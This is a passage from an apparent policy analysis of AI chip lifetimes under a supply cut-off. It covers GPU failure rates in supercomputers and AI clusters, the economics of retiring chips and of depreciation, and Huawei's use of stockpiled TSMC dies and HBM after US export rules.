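Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, appears to take a mean GPU life of 2.8 years from the same machine and to derive from it a much higher attrition rate, 30 percent a year. The conversion is correct if the risk of failure is constant, because the share of GPUs that fails within a year is then 1 − e^(−1/2.8), or 30 percent.

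A mean life of 2.8 years is too short to fit Ostrouchov and colleagues' data. The data cover more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation, about what Titan's 18,688 GPUs would accumulate in six years. With that mean life, Titan would have had roughly 36,000 failures over the period. The older GPUs had 4,220 failures, and only a few of the newer ones failed.

It is easy to underestimate GPU lifetime and get a figure near 2.8 years. The records cover more than 30,000 GPUs, including replacements, so each was observed for a little over three years on average. That average measures how long GPUs stayed in Titan, whether or not they failed. Averaging only the GPUs that failed would also give a short lifetime, because no failures could be observed after Titan shut down. Neither calculation accounts for the GPUs that were still working when observation ended and could have lasted longer.

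Dividing failures by GPU-years avoids this. The 4,220 failures over 100,000 GPU-years amount to 4.2 percent a year. But the newer GPUs probably account for between a fifth and a quarter of those GPU-years. Excluding them, the failure rate for the older GPUs was about 5 percent a year.

Even this figure could be too low, because Oak Ridge removed some GPUs before they failed. If all 9,500 GPUs replaced by July 2017 had been about to fail, the rate would be 11 percent a year, since Titan had run for about 84,000 GPU-years by then. That is an upper limit, so Titan is poor evidence for a permanent failure rate of 30 percent, although owners might still choose to retire old chips at that rate.

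### The same GPU in another building

Blue Waters had 4,228 K20X GPUs, most of them from the same manufacturing batch as Titan's. Its operators replaced 123 of them, less than 3 percent, in more than eight years. That is about 0.4 percent a year, less than a tenth of the rate for Titan's older GPUs.

Bode and colleagues call this remarkable but do not explain it. Silver corrodes faster in air that is hotter or contains more sulfur, so differences between the two machine rooms could account for much of the gap. If so, a chip's failure rate depends as much on the building as on the chip, and whoever controls the fabs cannot know how well a rival's data centers filter and cool their air.

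GPU faults at Blue Waters became more frequent as the GPUs aged, but leveled off from 2018 to 2021. The workload changed during that period, and GPU use fell sharply at the start of 2020. Because the failure rate stayed flat anyway, Bode and colleagues conclude that age rather than use caused the failures.

The machine also ran for nine years, although its operators had planned for five, according to insideHPC's *Into HPC History* (2022). By the end, Cray no longer stocked spare parts for it. The company had foreseen this and delivered several complete racks that other customers had retired, which Bode and colleagues expected to supply parts for years.

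### Newer chips in AI clusters

The K20X dates from 2012 and drew about 235 watts. An H100 can draw 700 and has HBM stacks in the same package as the processor. Chips in AI clusters might therefore fail faster than Titan's did.

The best-known newer figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days the run suffered 419 unplanned interruptions, according to a summary by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faulty HBM another 72, or about one hardware fault of this kind every six hours. The run amounted to about 2,400 GPU-years, so 220 faults correspond to 9 percent a year:

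220 / (16,384 × 54/365) ≈ 0.09

This would be the attrition rate only if every fault had destroyed a GPU, but many GPUs that crash work again after a reset. If one fault in three was permanent, as at Blue Waters, the rate would be 3 percent. The training run also lasted only 54 days. New clusters tend to lose defective units in their first months, which would make the figure too high for later years, but slow wear would not have had time to appear.

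Delta, an AI cluster at the University of Illinois, has a longer record. Cui and colleagues tracked 848 of its GPUs, a mixture of A100s and the related A40s, for 855 days. The system logged 63,253 errors, but most came from one GPU, which produced 99 percent of the more than 38,000 memory errors of a single type. That GPU once reported the same fault for 17 days because nobody had reset it.

Very few GPUs had serious memory faults. Double-bit errors affected six GPUs, failed attempts to swap in spare memory affected four, and memory errors that the GPU could not contain affected four. GPUs also lost contact with the rest of their server 31 times, often because of a loose connection. If each of these faults had permanently disabled a different GPU, Delta would have lost 45 GPUs in about 2,000 GPU-years, or a little over 2 percent a year. The true figure for these faults is probably well under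 1 percent, although Cui and colleagues do not report how many GPUs were replaced, and other kinds of fault may have permanently disabled some GPUs.

Delta's GPUs were used less heavily than Meta's, with average utilization of about 51 percent for the A100s and 40 percent for the A40s. The cluster also has 320 H100s, but they were still new during the study and averaged only 20 percent utilization, so they provide little evidence about wear.

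There seem to be no published replacement rates for the newest chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell. Most of the world's AI chips are also too new for anyone to know how reliable they will be in their eighth year. Any of them could have a hidden defect like Titan's, which took about two and a half years to appear.

### Where "one to three years" comes from

A popular claim is that data-center GPUs last only one to three years. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* helped spread it, citing an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traced the quotation to an anonymous investor's Twitter post, which included a screenshot of what looked like an interview. In it, the architect says that after a year or two of constant heavy use, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most".

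Goedecke suspects the interview came from Tegus, which pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. These experts have a reason to sound certain, because clients rehire the confident ones. The architect may well have worked at Google, but the quotation is only a guess, and someone with access to Google's replacement records could have given a number.

There is better evidence against the claim than for it. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, at full utilization. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. Goedecke also found an anonymous comment about a university cluster that lost less than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years, which would be under 4 percent a year. These statements are not failure rates, and Goedecke concedes that Amazon might be replacing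 dead A100s from a stockpile. Blue Waters is stronger evidence, because more than 97 percent of its GPUs lasted over eight years.

The architect could still be right about some heavily used chips. Meta's 9 percent figure comes from chips used that heavily, and nobody has published a survival curve for H100s that have trained models continuously for five years. But if three years were the limit, most of the A100s that cloud companies bought in 2020 and 2021 would have stopped working by 2024.

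### Three attrition rates

The evidence supports a range of rates of permanent failure. Each of the three below is close to a figure that operators have recorded, but none is a measurement of today's AI chips.

| Attrition rate | Closest evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Low: 2 percent a year | Titan's coolest GPUs; the upper estimate for Delta | good cooling, moderate use, no serious defect |
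| Middle: 5 percent a year | all of Titan's older GPUs | uneven cooling and some defective parts |
| High: 10 percent a year | Meta's H100s if every fault was permanent; Titan if every replaced GPU had been about to fail | constant heavy use, few repairs |

The low rate could be lower still, since Blue Waters lost only 0.4 percent of its GPUs a year. But those GPUs used a third of the power of an H100, and it would be rash to assume that a rival's whole stock would fail as rarely. Rates of 20 percent or more have occurred only in a group of GPUs with a known defect, and only for part of their lives.

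A country that expected no replacements would treat its chips more carefully than Meta does. Better cooling is the most promising measure, because the difference between 2 and 8 percent on Titan came from GPUs in different positions within the same cages. Lighter use should help mainly by reducing heat and current. Running chips at a lower clock speed is probably better than switching them on and off, which strains the solder. The evidence on workload is mixed. Titan's failures partly followed its job scheduling, while those at Blue Waters continued at the same pace after the GPUs became less busy. Slower chips also do less work, so the owner would give up computing power now to have more later.

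Salvage lowers the rate more predictably. If technicians can revive a share r of the GPUs that fail, the effective attrition rate is a × (1 − r). Reviving 40 percent of them would reduce the middle rate from 5 percent to 3. On Titan the share might have been much higher, because thousands of GPUs failed only because a resistor did. Faults in the processor or the HBM could not be repaired, but a card with a dead processor can still supply parts for others. With good cooling and a competent repair shop, a country might cut the middle rate to 2–3 percent.

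A bad batch would have the opposite effect. A country that had bought most of its chips from one production run could see them start to fail together after two or three years with little trouble, as Oak Ridge did. Oak Ridge solved the problem by getting 9,500 replacement GPUs, but a country under a cut-off would have to change the resistors by hand.

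## When an old chip stops being worth running: the Nvidia A100

Most of Titan's GPUs still worked when Oak Ridge shut the supercomputer down in 2019. Goedecke points out that Titan could have kept running, but the laboratory got more for its money and maintenance effort from a newer one, Summit. The GPUs had reached the end of their economic life, the time for which a chip is worth its power, space and upkeep, before most of them failed.

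MIRI's companion post relies on chips becoming obsolete, and Nvidia's A100 is a good test of that. It went on sale in 2020, and Nvidia has released three newer generations since. Few A100s seem to have failed. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that operators of the Delta cluster physically replaced only 0.36 percent of their A100s a year. If owners had stopped using the A100 by now, obsolescence would be the likely reason.

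### Four generations of Nvidia chips

The table gives Nvidia's rated figures for the main server version of each chip. Speed is in trillions of 16-bit calculations a second (teraFLOP/s).

| | A100 | H100 | B200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
| Speed, teraFLOP/s | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 80 | 192 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8.0 |
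| Power, watts | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Speed per watt (A100 = 1) | 1 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Bandwidth per watt (A100 = 1) | 1 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

A B200 is about seven times as fast as an A100 but draws two and a half times the power, so it does only about three times as much work per watt. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller. To produce each word, a chip has to read the language model's weights from memory, and when it serves few users at once, this takes longer than the arithmetic. For such work, an H100 does no more per watt than an A100. This helps explain why A100s have stayed busy running finished models (inference).

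Newer chips also do more per watt by calculating with shorter numbers. The H100 can use 8-bit numbers and the B200 4-bit ones, while the A100 needs 16 bits for the same kind of arithmetic. If each chip uses the shortest format it supports, the B200 does more than ten times as many calculations per watt as the A100. Shorter numbers don't help with work that needs high precision, such as many scientific simulations.

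Nvidia's newest generation on sale is Vera Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported that shipments had started, and the server maker Supermicro was shipping full racks by late September 2026, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). A rack holds 72 GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 20.7 terabytes in total. Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at about five times the 4-bit speed of its predecessor, for roughly twice the power.

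On those figures, Rubin would do about two and a half times as much computing per watt as Blackwell. Nvidia says a Rubin rack produces about ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per megawatt as the equivalent Blackwell rack (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). The rest of that gain would have to come from memory, faster links between chips, software and the choice of workload, so an operator running a different workload should expect less.

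### The retirement rule

An operator with power to spare has no reason to retire a working A100 just because a better chip exists. It can install the new chip alongside and keep both for as long as each earns more than it costs to run. A shortage of power changes this, because the new chip can't have a kilowatt that the A100 is using. The operator should then replace the A100 when

V_new − V_old > P

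V is the yearly value of a chip's output per kilowatt, and P is the new chip's price per kilowatt, spread over the years it will be used. Running costs cancel out because each kilowatt costs about the same to supply, cool and house, whichever chip uses it.

Suppose an operator uses one megawatt of power to run A100s and is considering replacing them with B200s. Including its share of the server and cooling, each A100 might need 0.8 kilowatts and each B200 1.8, so the megawatt can run 1,250 A100s or about 550 B200s. Zeoli reports that an A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. The investor Tunguz (2026) recorded a B200 rent of $4.95 an hour in April. This example assumes that an A100 rents for $1.30 an hour and that customers rent either chip 70 percent of the time. A B200 costs $60,000, including its share of servers and networking, and is depreciated over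 five years.

| Millions of dollars a year, for one megawatt | Keep the A100s | Switch to B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| Power, space and upkeep | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| Price of new chips | 0 | −6.6 |
| What is left | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The two options are worth almost the same, so the operator would probably not switch, but that depends on the B200's rent. In early March the B200 rented for $2.31, and at that price the A100s would have earned more even if the B200s had been free. By November 28 the implied rent had reached $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rent, switching would bring in an extra $22 million a year for $6.6 million worth of chips.

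The example leaves out interest and the cost of rebuilding. Rajgopal (2026) notes in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that new chips often don't fit where the old ones stood and may need new buildings, power supplies and cooling. Those costs keep some old chips running a little longer than the rule suggests.

### If there is nothing newer to buy

Now take the B200 off the market. The operator can only compare its A100s with an empty rack, and the rule becomes: keep running them as long as

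V_old > C

where C is the yearly cost of power and upkeep per kilowatt. In the example the A100s bring in $10.0 million and cost $3.1 million to run. Their rent could fall by more than two thirds before it made sense to switch them off.

The margin is probably wider for a state. Zeoli's running cost consists of about $0.05 an hour for electricity and $0.36 for space in someone else's data center. A state that already owned the buildings would save less than $0.36 an hour by removing a chip. Even if it had to pay the full $0.36, electricity could become almost 19 times as expensive before an A100 renting for $1.30 an hour made a loss. A cut-off would also tend to raise the value of the chips' output, since the country would have fewer of them, and each chip that failed would free some power for the rest.

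Some chips do eventually reach the limit. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed the V100, the A100's predecessor from 2017, at as little as 5 cents an hour in September 2026, which is about what Zeoli thinks an A100's electricity costs. The big cloud companies stop offering chips at around that age. Google and Microsoft dropped the K80 after about seven years, Microsoft dropped the V100 after eight, and Google dropped the P100 in September 2026 after nine. Zeoli writes that the companies didn't drop any of these chips because they had stopped working. These companies could buy better chips, so a country that couldn't would have reason to keep its old ones longer.

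The age at which cloud companies retire their chips is therefore a poor guide to how fast a country's computing power would shrink under a complete cut-off. A forecast should subtract only the chips that break, at the rates operators have measured. It should not also subtract obsolete chips, because their owner would have every reason to keep them.

### The argument over accounting lifetimes

Most of the public debate about chip lifetimes is about company profits. When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the chip's expected useful life, which is called depreciation. In Rajgopal's example, a $40,000 chip adds $10,000 to yearly expenses over a four-year life but $5,000 over an eight-year life, so assuming a longer life makes the company look more profitable.

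Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 collapse of the American housing market, accuses technology companies of abusing depreciation accounting. He estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025). He argues that Nvidia releases a new product every 12 to 18 months, which shortens the economic life of its earlier products.

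Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, reached a similar view because he worries that big companies can underprice AI services, while customers are still choosing a supplier, by spreading chip costs over too many years. His *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the chips' useful life at one to three years, while the companies use five to six in their accounts. Part of his evidence is weak because it relies on the remark by an unnamed Google architect that Goedecke traced to an anonymous Twitter post.

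Kshirsagar's economic argument is better. In *AI Chip Lifespans*, a follow-up he wrote for Princeton CITP in December 2025, he disputes Nvidia's claim that old chips find new buyers. He thinks there are too few buyers to absorb what the largest companies will discard, and that most of those with the power and cooling to run used chips are also trying to sell them. He also applies the retirement rule, under which a data center short of power will give it to the chips that earn the most per kilowatt. Rental prices seemed to support him. The H100's had fallen from over $8 an hour to $2.10 and the A100's to $1.35, which he took to be barely more than running costs. But if the A100 cost $0.40 an hour to run, as Zeoli estimates, it was still earning more than three times its running cost.

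The cloud companies assume much longer lives. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all settled on six years for their servers by 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs almost exclusively, also uses six years, while its smaller competitors Lambda and Nebius use five and four. SiliconANGLE defends the long schedules on the grounds that a chip trains large models for two years, answers users' queries for two more, and then does batch work that isn't urgent. But it expects the big companies to shorten their schedules to five years.

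Ma reports that the research firm Alpine Macro gave three reasons to think Burry exaggerates. New software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Inference seldom needs the latest hardware, so a larger number of old chips can do the same job. And China is short of chips and will take whatever it can get.

Burry's criticism of the accounting could hold even if he is wrong about the chips. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) notes that his thesis leaves room for old GPUs to keep some commercial value. By Zeoli's figures, an H100 bought in 2023 for $40,000 would have earned about $32,500 after running costs in its first year but only about $12,000 a year by its fourth. Half of its six-year earnings arrive in the first two years, so charging an equal share of the cost every year overstates early profits. A country under a cut-off doesn't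 need its chips to repay investors, so none of this affects it.

Bitcoin mining machines did become useless within a couple of years. David Rosenthal's *Depreciation* (2025) recalls an estimate that they had an economic life of 16 months, although their owners spread the cost over five years. But the Bitcoin network issues a fixed number of new coins however many machines compete for them, so each faster machine reduces what the others earn. An A100 still does the same calculations when someone else switches on a Rubin. Its owner may have to charge less for them but can still use the results.

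### What happened to old chips in 2026

Over the following year, rents rose, contrary to what the pessimists had expected. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that by mid-October customers were paying $2.74 on one index of actual transactions, while the typical advertised price was $3.53. Kshirsagar had predicted that H100s in power-constrained data centers would be uneconomic at any rent once Blackwell chips were plentiful, but so far that has not happened.

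The A100 also stayed in demand. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief said the company had just signed an A100 contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. CoreWeave had also raised prices by about 25 percent across its products in July. Used A100s had kept most of their original value, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*.

Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, said in February that the company had never retired an A100 server. He made an exception for servers that had failed, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026), so his claim is about how long the servers are worth running, not how often they break down. He also said that some customers could not move to Blackwell because their scientific calculations needed more precision than it offered, so the A100 is not obsolete for them.

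Amazon, CoreWeave and Nvidia benefit if investors believe that chips last, so their statements deserve some suspicion. The CoreWeave contract is stronger evidence, because a customer has agreed to pay for a chip until it is nine years old. Profits from AI computing are smaller than the rents suggest. Blockworks cites an estimate by the analyst Azeem Azhar that AI computing outside China earned $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion in depreciation.

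Rents for old chips are high in large part because new ones are hard to get. CoreWeave said that a working data center is valuable because new capacity is scarce, and Duprey quotes Nvidia's finance chief as saying he expects supply to remain a constraint through the company's 2028 fiscal year. Many operators would replace their A100s at today's rents but can't get enough newer chips. The shortage works like a mild cut-off, and owners have responded as the retirement rule predicts, by keeping old chips and charging more for them. Demand for AI also grew quickly over the same months, so the scarcity of new chips explains only part of the increase. Duprey warns that Vera Rubin could ease the shortage and weaken demand for old chips, which a cut-off would prevent.

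### Leaving the frontier

Epoch AI has measured the "frontier lifespan" of chips, which it defines as the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A model counts as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For the V100 and newer designs, the median lifespan is 3.9 years and the range is 2.3 to 4.5. Older designs had a median of 2.6 years, but they date from a less standardized period, and each was used to train only about two frontier models on average, compared with nine for the newer designs.

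The 3.9-year median is based on only five chip designs. Epoch AI excluded any chip that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, since it might do so again. Leaving out chips still in use could make the median too short, the same problem of censored data that Titan's records had. Using publication dates has the opposite effect, because companies often announce a model weeks or months after they finish training it. Epoch AI also could not identify the hardware behind 24 frontier models, but it believes only nine of them could affect the result.

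Epoch AI assumes that some chips, including the A100, will no longer be used to train frontier models. A chip can drop out of frontier training without getting any slower, because developers train each new generation of top-ten models with more compute. Training one on A100s would require too many chips for too long. Smaller training runs continued for years on some chip designs. When Epoch AI counted all notable models, the longest-lived chip stayed in use for training for 6.5 years.

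An A100 cluster could still carry out training runs that worry people who want to restrain AI. Ten thousand A100s running at their full rated speed would take 3.7 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the training limit in MIRI's draft, while the same number of H100s would take 1.2 days. If both ran at half speed, the A100s would take only about a week, five days longer than the H100s.

Old chips can also run large new models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored as 4-bit numbers, takes up about 500 gigabytes. It fits on two Rubin GPUs or seven A100s, and a standard A100 server has eight. The A100s would be slower, partly because they have to expand the 4-bit numbers before calculating with them. Because better methods keep improving what a model of a given size can do, an A100 today can run far more capable models than any that existed when Nvidia launched it.

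### Which kind of obsolescence a controller can impose

A controller that keeps its own access to new chips can make the target's chips fall further behind every year. To match the 16-bit speed of 10,000 B200s, the target would need about 72,000 A100s, which would draw 29 megawatts compared with 10 for the B200s. The ratio gets worse against Rubin and its successors. The target's share of world compute falls, its training runs take longer than its rivals', and it needs more electricity for the same result. The gap widens faster when the controller's own chips improve faster, so MIRI's plan to slow chip research would weaken this effect.

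The controller cannot make the target's existing chips stop working, and withholding newer ones removes the usual reason for retiring them. Nvidia can drop an old design from its software updates, as it did for the V100's generation in August 2025, but the last version that supports the design still runs. The owner would miss later software improvements like those that doubled or tripled the A100's speed, unless its own programmers could make them. To switch off a working chip remotely, the controller would need something like the expiring licenses that Scher and colleagues describe, which chips already sold don't have.

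How much the gap hurts the target depends on what it uses AI for. A company selling AI services abroad is more like the Bitcoin miners, because a competitor's better chips reduce what its own can earn. The same may be true of cyberattack and defense, where the stronger system wins. But designing drugs or translating documents is just as useful whatever chips other countries have. A government that uses AI mainly to watch its own citizens would also lose little, because those citizens would have no newer chips either.

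## Living off stockpiles: Huawei after the 2020 foundry cut-off

No country has yet lost its whole supply of advanced chips, but Huawei, the Chinese phone and telecoms manufacturer, lost most of its supply in 2020. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designs Kirin processors for phones and Ascend processors for AI, and TSMC used to make both. After American rules ended that arrangement, Huawei relied on stockpiled chips while it looked for a manufacturer in China. It had a Chinese-made phone processor within three years. Its AI chips depended on foreign parts for longer, and Huawei ran short of memory for them before it ran short of processors.

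### Four months to collect the last chips

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign buyers that need a license for American goods. TSMC kept supplying Huawei because the listing did not cover chips that a Taiwanese company made in Taiwan. A year later, Commerce published a rule (Federal Register, 2020) that required an American license for chips Huawei had designed if the foreign factory making them relied on American machines or on machines built with American technology, as TSMC's factories did.

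The rule took effect on May 15, 2020, but foundries could ship chips already in production by then until the end of September 14. According to the Commerce Department's announcement, carried by Converge Digest, the 120-day grace period was meant to spare foreign foundries an immediate loss. *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* (Frumusanu, 2020) reports that TSMC stopped processing new orders from Huawei on the day the rule took effect. Huawei could therefore use the grace period to collect chips but not to order more.

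Huawei had received a much earlier warning with the 2019 listing. It began to stockpile components at the end of that year, according to a Nikkei report that Android Authority cites. It also had TSMC make more of its newest phone processor, the Kirin 9000, according to Gizchina's *Huawei Kirin 9000 squeezes TSMC's 5nm production capacity*, a weak source. Later events are a better guide to the size of the stockpile.

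### Two years of phone processors

Huawei shipped 240 million phones in 2019, and by the summer of 2020 it had overtaken Samsung as the world's largest phone maker. Barrett (2020) reports that in August Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, said its phones had "no chip supply". The Mate 40, due that autumn, would be the last phone with Huawei's most advanced processor, according to Caixin's *Huawei Says Supply of Flagship Chipsets to End Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). In November Huawei sold its Honor phone brand so that Honor could buy foreign chips again.

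The market research firm Counterpoint tracked how quickly HiSilicon's phone processors disappeared. The figures come from TechNode (2022), SiliconANGLE's *Huawei has finally depleted its stockpile of advanced chips for smartphones* (2022) and Yuan.

| Quarter | HiSilicon's share of the world's phone processors |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2020 | 16 percent |
| Third quarter of 2021 | 3 percent |
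| Second quarter of 2022 | 0.4 percent |
| Third quarter of 2022 | about zero |

Counterpoint concluded that the stock was gone. It had lasted about two years only because Huawei used fewer and fewer processors. If the market stayed the same size and the share fell in a straight line between the points in the table, Huawei used about six months' worth of processors after the deadline, measured at its earlier shipping rate. If the share fell fastest at the start, the stock was even smaller.

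Huawei kept selling phones. Counterpoint Research's *China Smartphone Sales Fall 12% YoY in Q3 2022* reports that Huawei's sales in China rose 4.8 percent from a year earlier, while the market shrank by 12 percent. Since Huawei's own processors had run out, most of these phones must have used other companies' chips. Its net margin fell to 5 percent in the first half of 2022, from 9.8 percent a year before, according to Asia Times. By then Honor, which could buy foreign chips freely, was one of the three largest phone makers in China.

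Huawei returned to the top of the market in 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro, whose processor SMIC made on imported DUV machines, without EUV. Huawei gained market share in the third quarter of that year, even though global phone sales were at their lowest third-quarter level in a decade, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Counterpoint Research* (2023). A year later, its chip unit HiSilicon's revenue from phone processors had risen by 178 percent, mostly because of mid-range models, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei's HiSilicon chip unit shows stunning year-over-year growth in Q3*.

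The Chinese processors are not as good as the ones TSMC would have made. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis assessment that Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, the most advanced chip made in China when it came out in late 2025, performed like the processor of a three-year-old flagship phone. Huawei had advantages that few other targets of a cut-off would have, since SMIC was already a large company and had bought its machines before the rules tightened.

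### AI processors from TSMC

The 2020 rule also covered the Ascend chips, but TSMC unknowingly kept making their processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. The Ascend 910B contains one of these dies and the more powerful 910C contains two. Intermediaries ordered the dies from TSMC and passed them to Huawei. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's latest AI chip and found a TSMC processor inside, and TSMC cut off the customer it held responsible. Huawei told Bloomberg that it had not produced chips through TSMC since the 2020 rule, according to Fortune (2024).

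The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the number of dies at more than 2 million, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put it at more than 2.9 million in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million.

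Those dies could have supplied nearly all of Huawei's AI chips for two years. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those shipments would have required between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies, not counting any lost in packaging. By the time TSMC acted, the dies had been delivered. The United States can fine companies that break its export rules, which may deter future intermediaries but does not recover the dies.

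The number of dies SMIC made is less clear. According to 3DTested, JPMorgan expected Chinese factories to produce 600,000 to 650,000 large dies in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026. Patel and colleagues expected more than twice as many for 2025. The higher estimates now look closer to the truth. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will build just over a million chips of its new Ascend 950 series in 2026. Those chips would take about 1.2 million dies of the size JPMorgan counted, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to make most of them.

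### A year of memory in one month

An Ascend 910C also needs eight stacks of HBM, and in 2024 Chinese companies could not make HBM in quantity. The United States announced restrictions on selling it to China on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* notes that Chinese buyers had known of the plan for months, because Bloomberg had reported it in August.

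They bought about 13 million stacks in all, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. It had memory to spare because it had failed to win orders from Western designers of AI chips. The Ascends that Huawei shipped in 2025 contained about 5.8 million stacks, and making them would have used 7.3 million if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging. The stacks Samsung supplied in that one month were therefore enough for about a year of production.

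Epoch AI has calculated how long the stock would last. It assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and that one chip in five fails in packaging. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used up

(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) / 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks

on about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. HBM smuggled in during 2025 saved some of the stockpile and raised that number to 430,000, though Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

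Patel and colleagues believe that memory was already limiting Huawei's production in 2025. They estimate that with enough HBM for every die, Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascends that year instead of 805,000. For 2026, they expected that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs with unlimited memory, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. The 5 million figure depends on optimistic assumptions about SMIC. But the Chinese government also seems to have considered memory the bottleneck. In trade talks in 2025, it asked Washington to relax the limits on HBM and did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

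### How Huawei made more chips anyway

Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship the same number. Epoch AI groups the chips by the memory they use.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
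| Ascend 910C | stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The forecast by Patel and colleagues was roughly right about Chinese HBM. They expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch AI now counts 240,000. But they underestimated Huawei's willingness to do without HBM. They had mentioned slower memory as an option but considered it unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei used it in the 950PR, a chip for the step in which a model reads the user's prompt. That step involves a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip fetches from memory, so slow memory reduces speed less there. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C, and Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which writes the response.

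Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million Ascends are equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 2026 production to 23 million, so Huawei still makes less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's software is also less mature, so the gap is probably wider in practice. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which is full of Ascends, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

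Prices suggest that HBM became scarcer during 2026. By September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for an Ascend 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier (China Economic Review, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits*, 2026). In November *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarized a report by The Information that a unit of recent HBM sold for about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year before. Huawei had told some customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some to find the memory themselves. Both Korean companies say they comply with the export rules. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes. HBM is also scarce worldwide, so the American restriction explains only part of the price.

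### When will China have its own HBM?

Manufacturers build HBM from DRAM, the ordinary kind of memory. The share of world DRAM revenue going to CXMT, China's largest memory maker, rose from 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 10 percent a year later, according to 李 (2026), in *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战*. Patel and colleagues write that CXMT, too, stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected to be put on the Entity List.

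HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM, and estimates of CXMT's output differ. Patel and colleagues predicted about 2 million stacks for 2026. The 240,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate would contain about half that many. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume yet and that Huawei has not named the source of the HBM it ships under its own brand. If some of that memory is foreign, Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese supply is too high.

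Huawei is also designing its own memory. According to 王 (2026), in *华为定制HBM方案曝光*, it will present a custom HBM with twice as many data connections as the latest standard at a conference in February 2027, but it is unclear whether this design is related to the memory planned for the Ascend. The conference requires measurements from real silicon, so at least some chips have been made, but this does not show that the design can be mass-produced.

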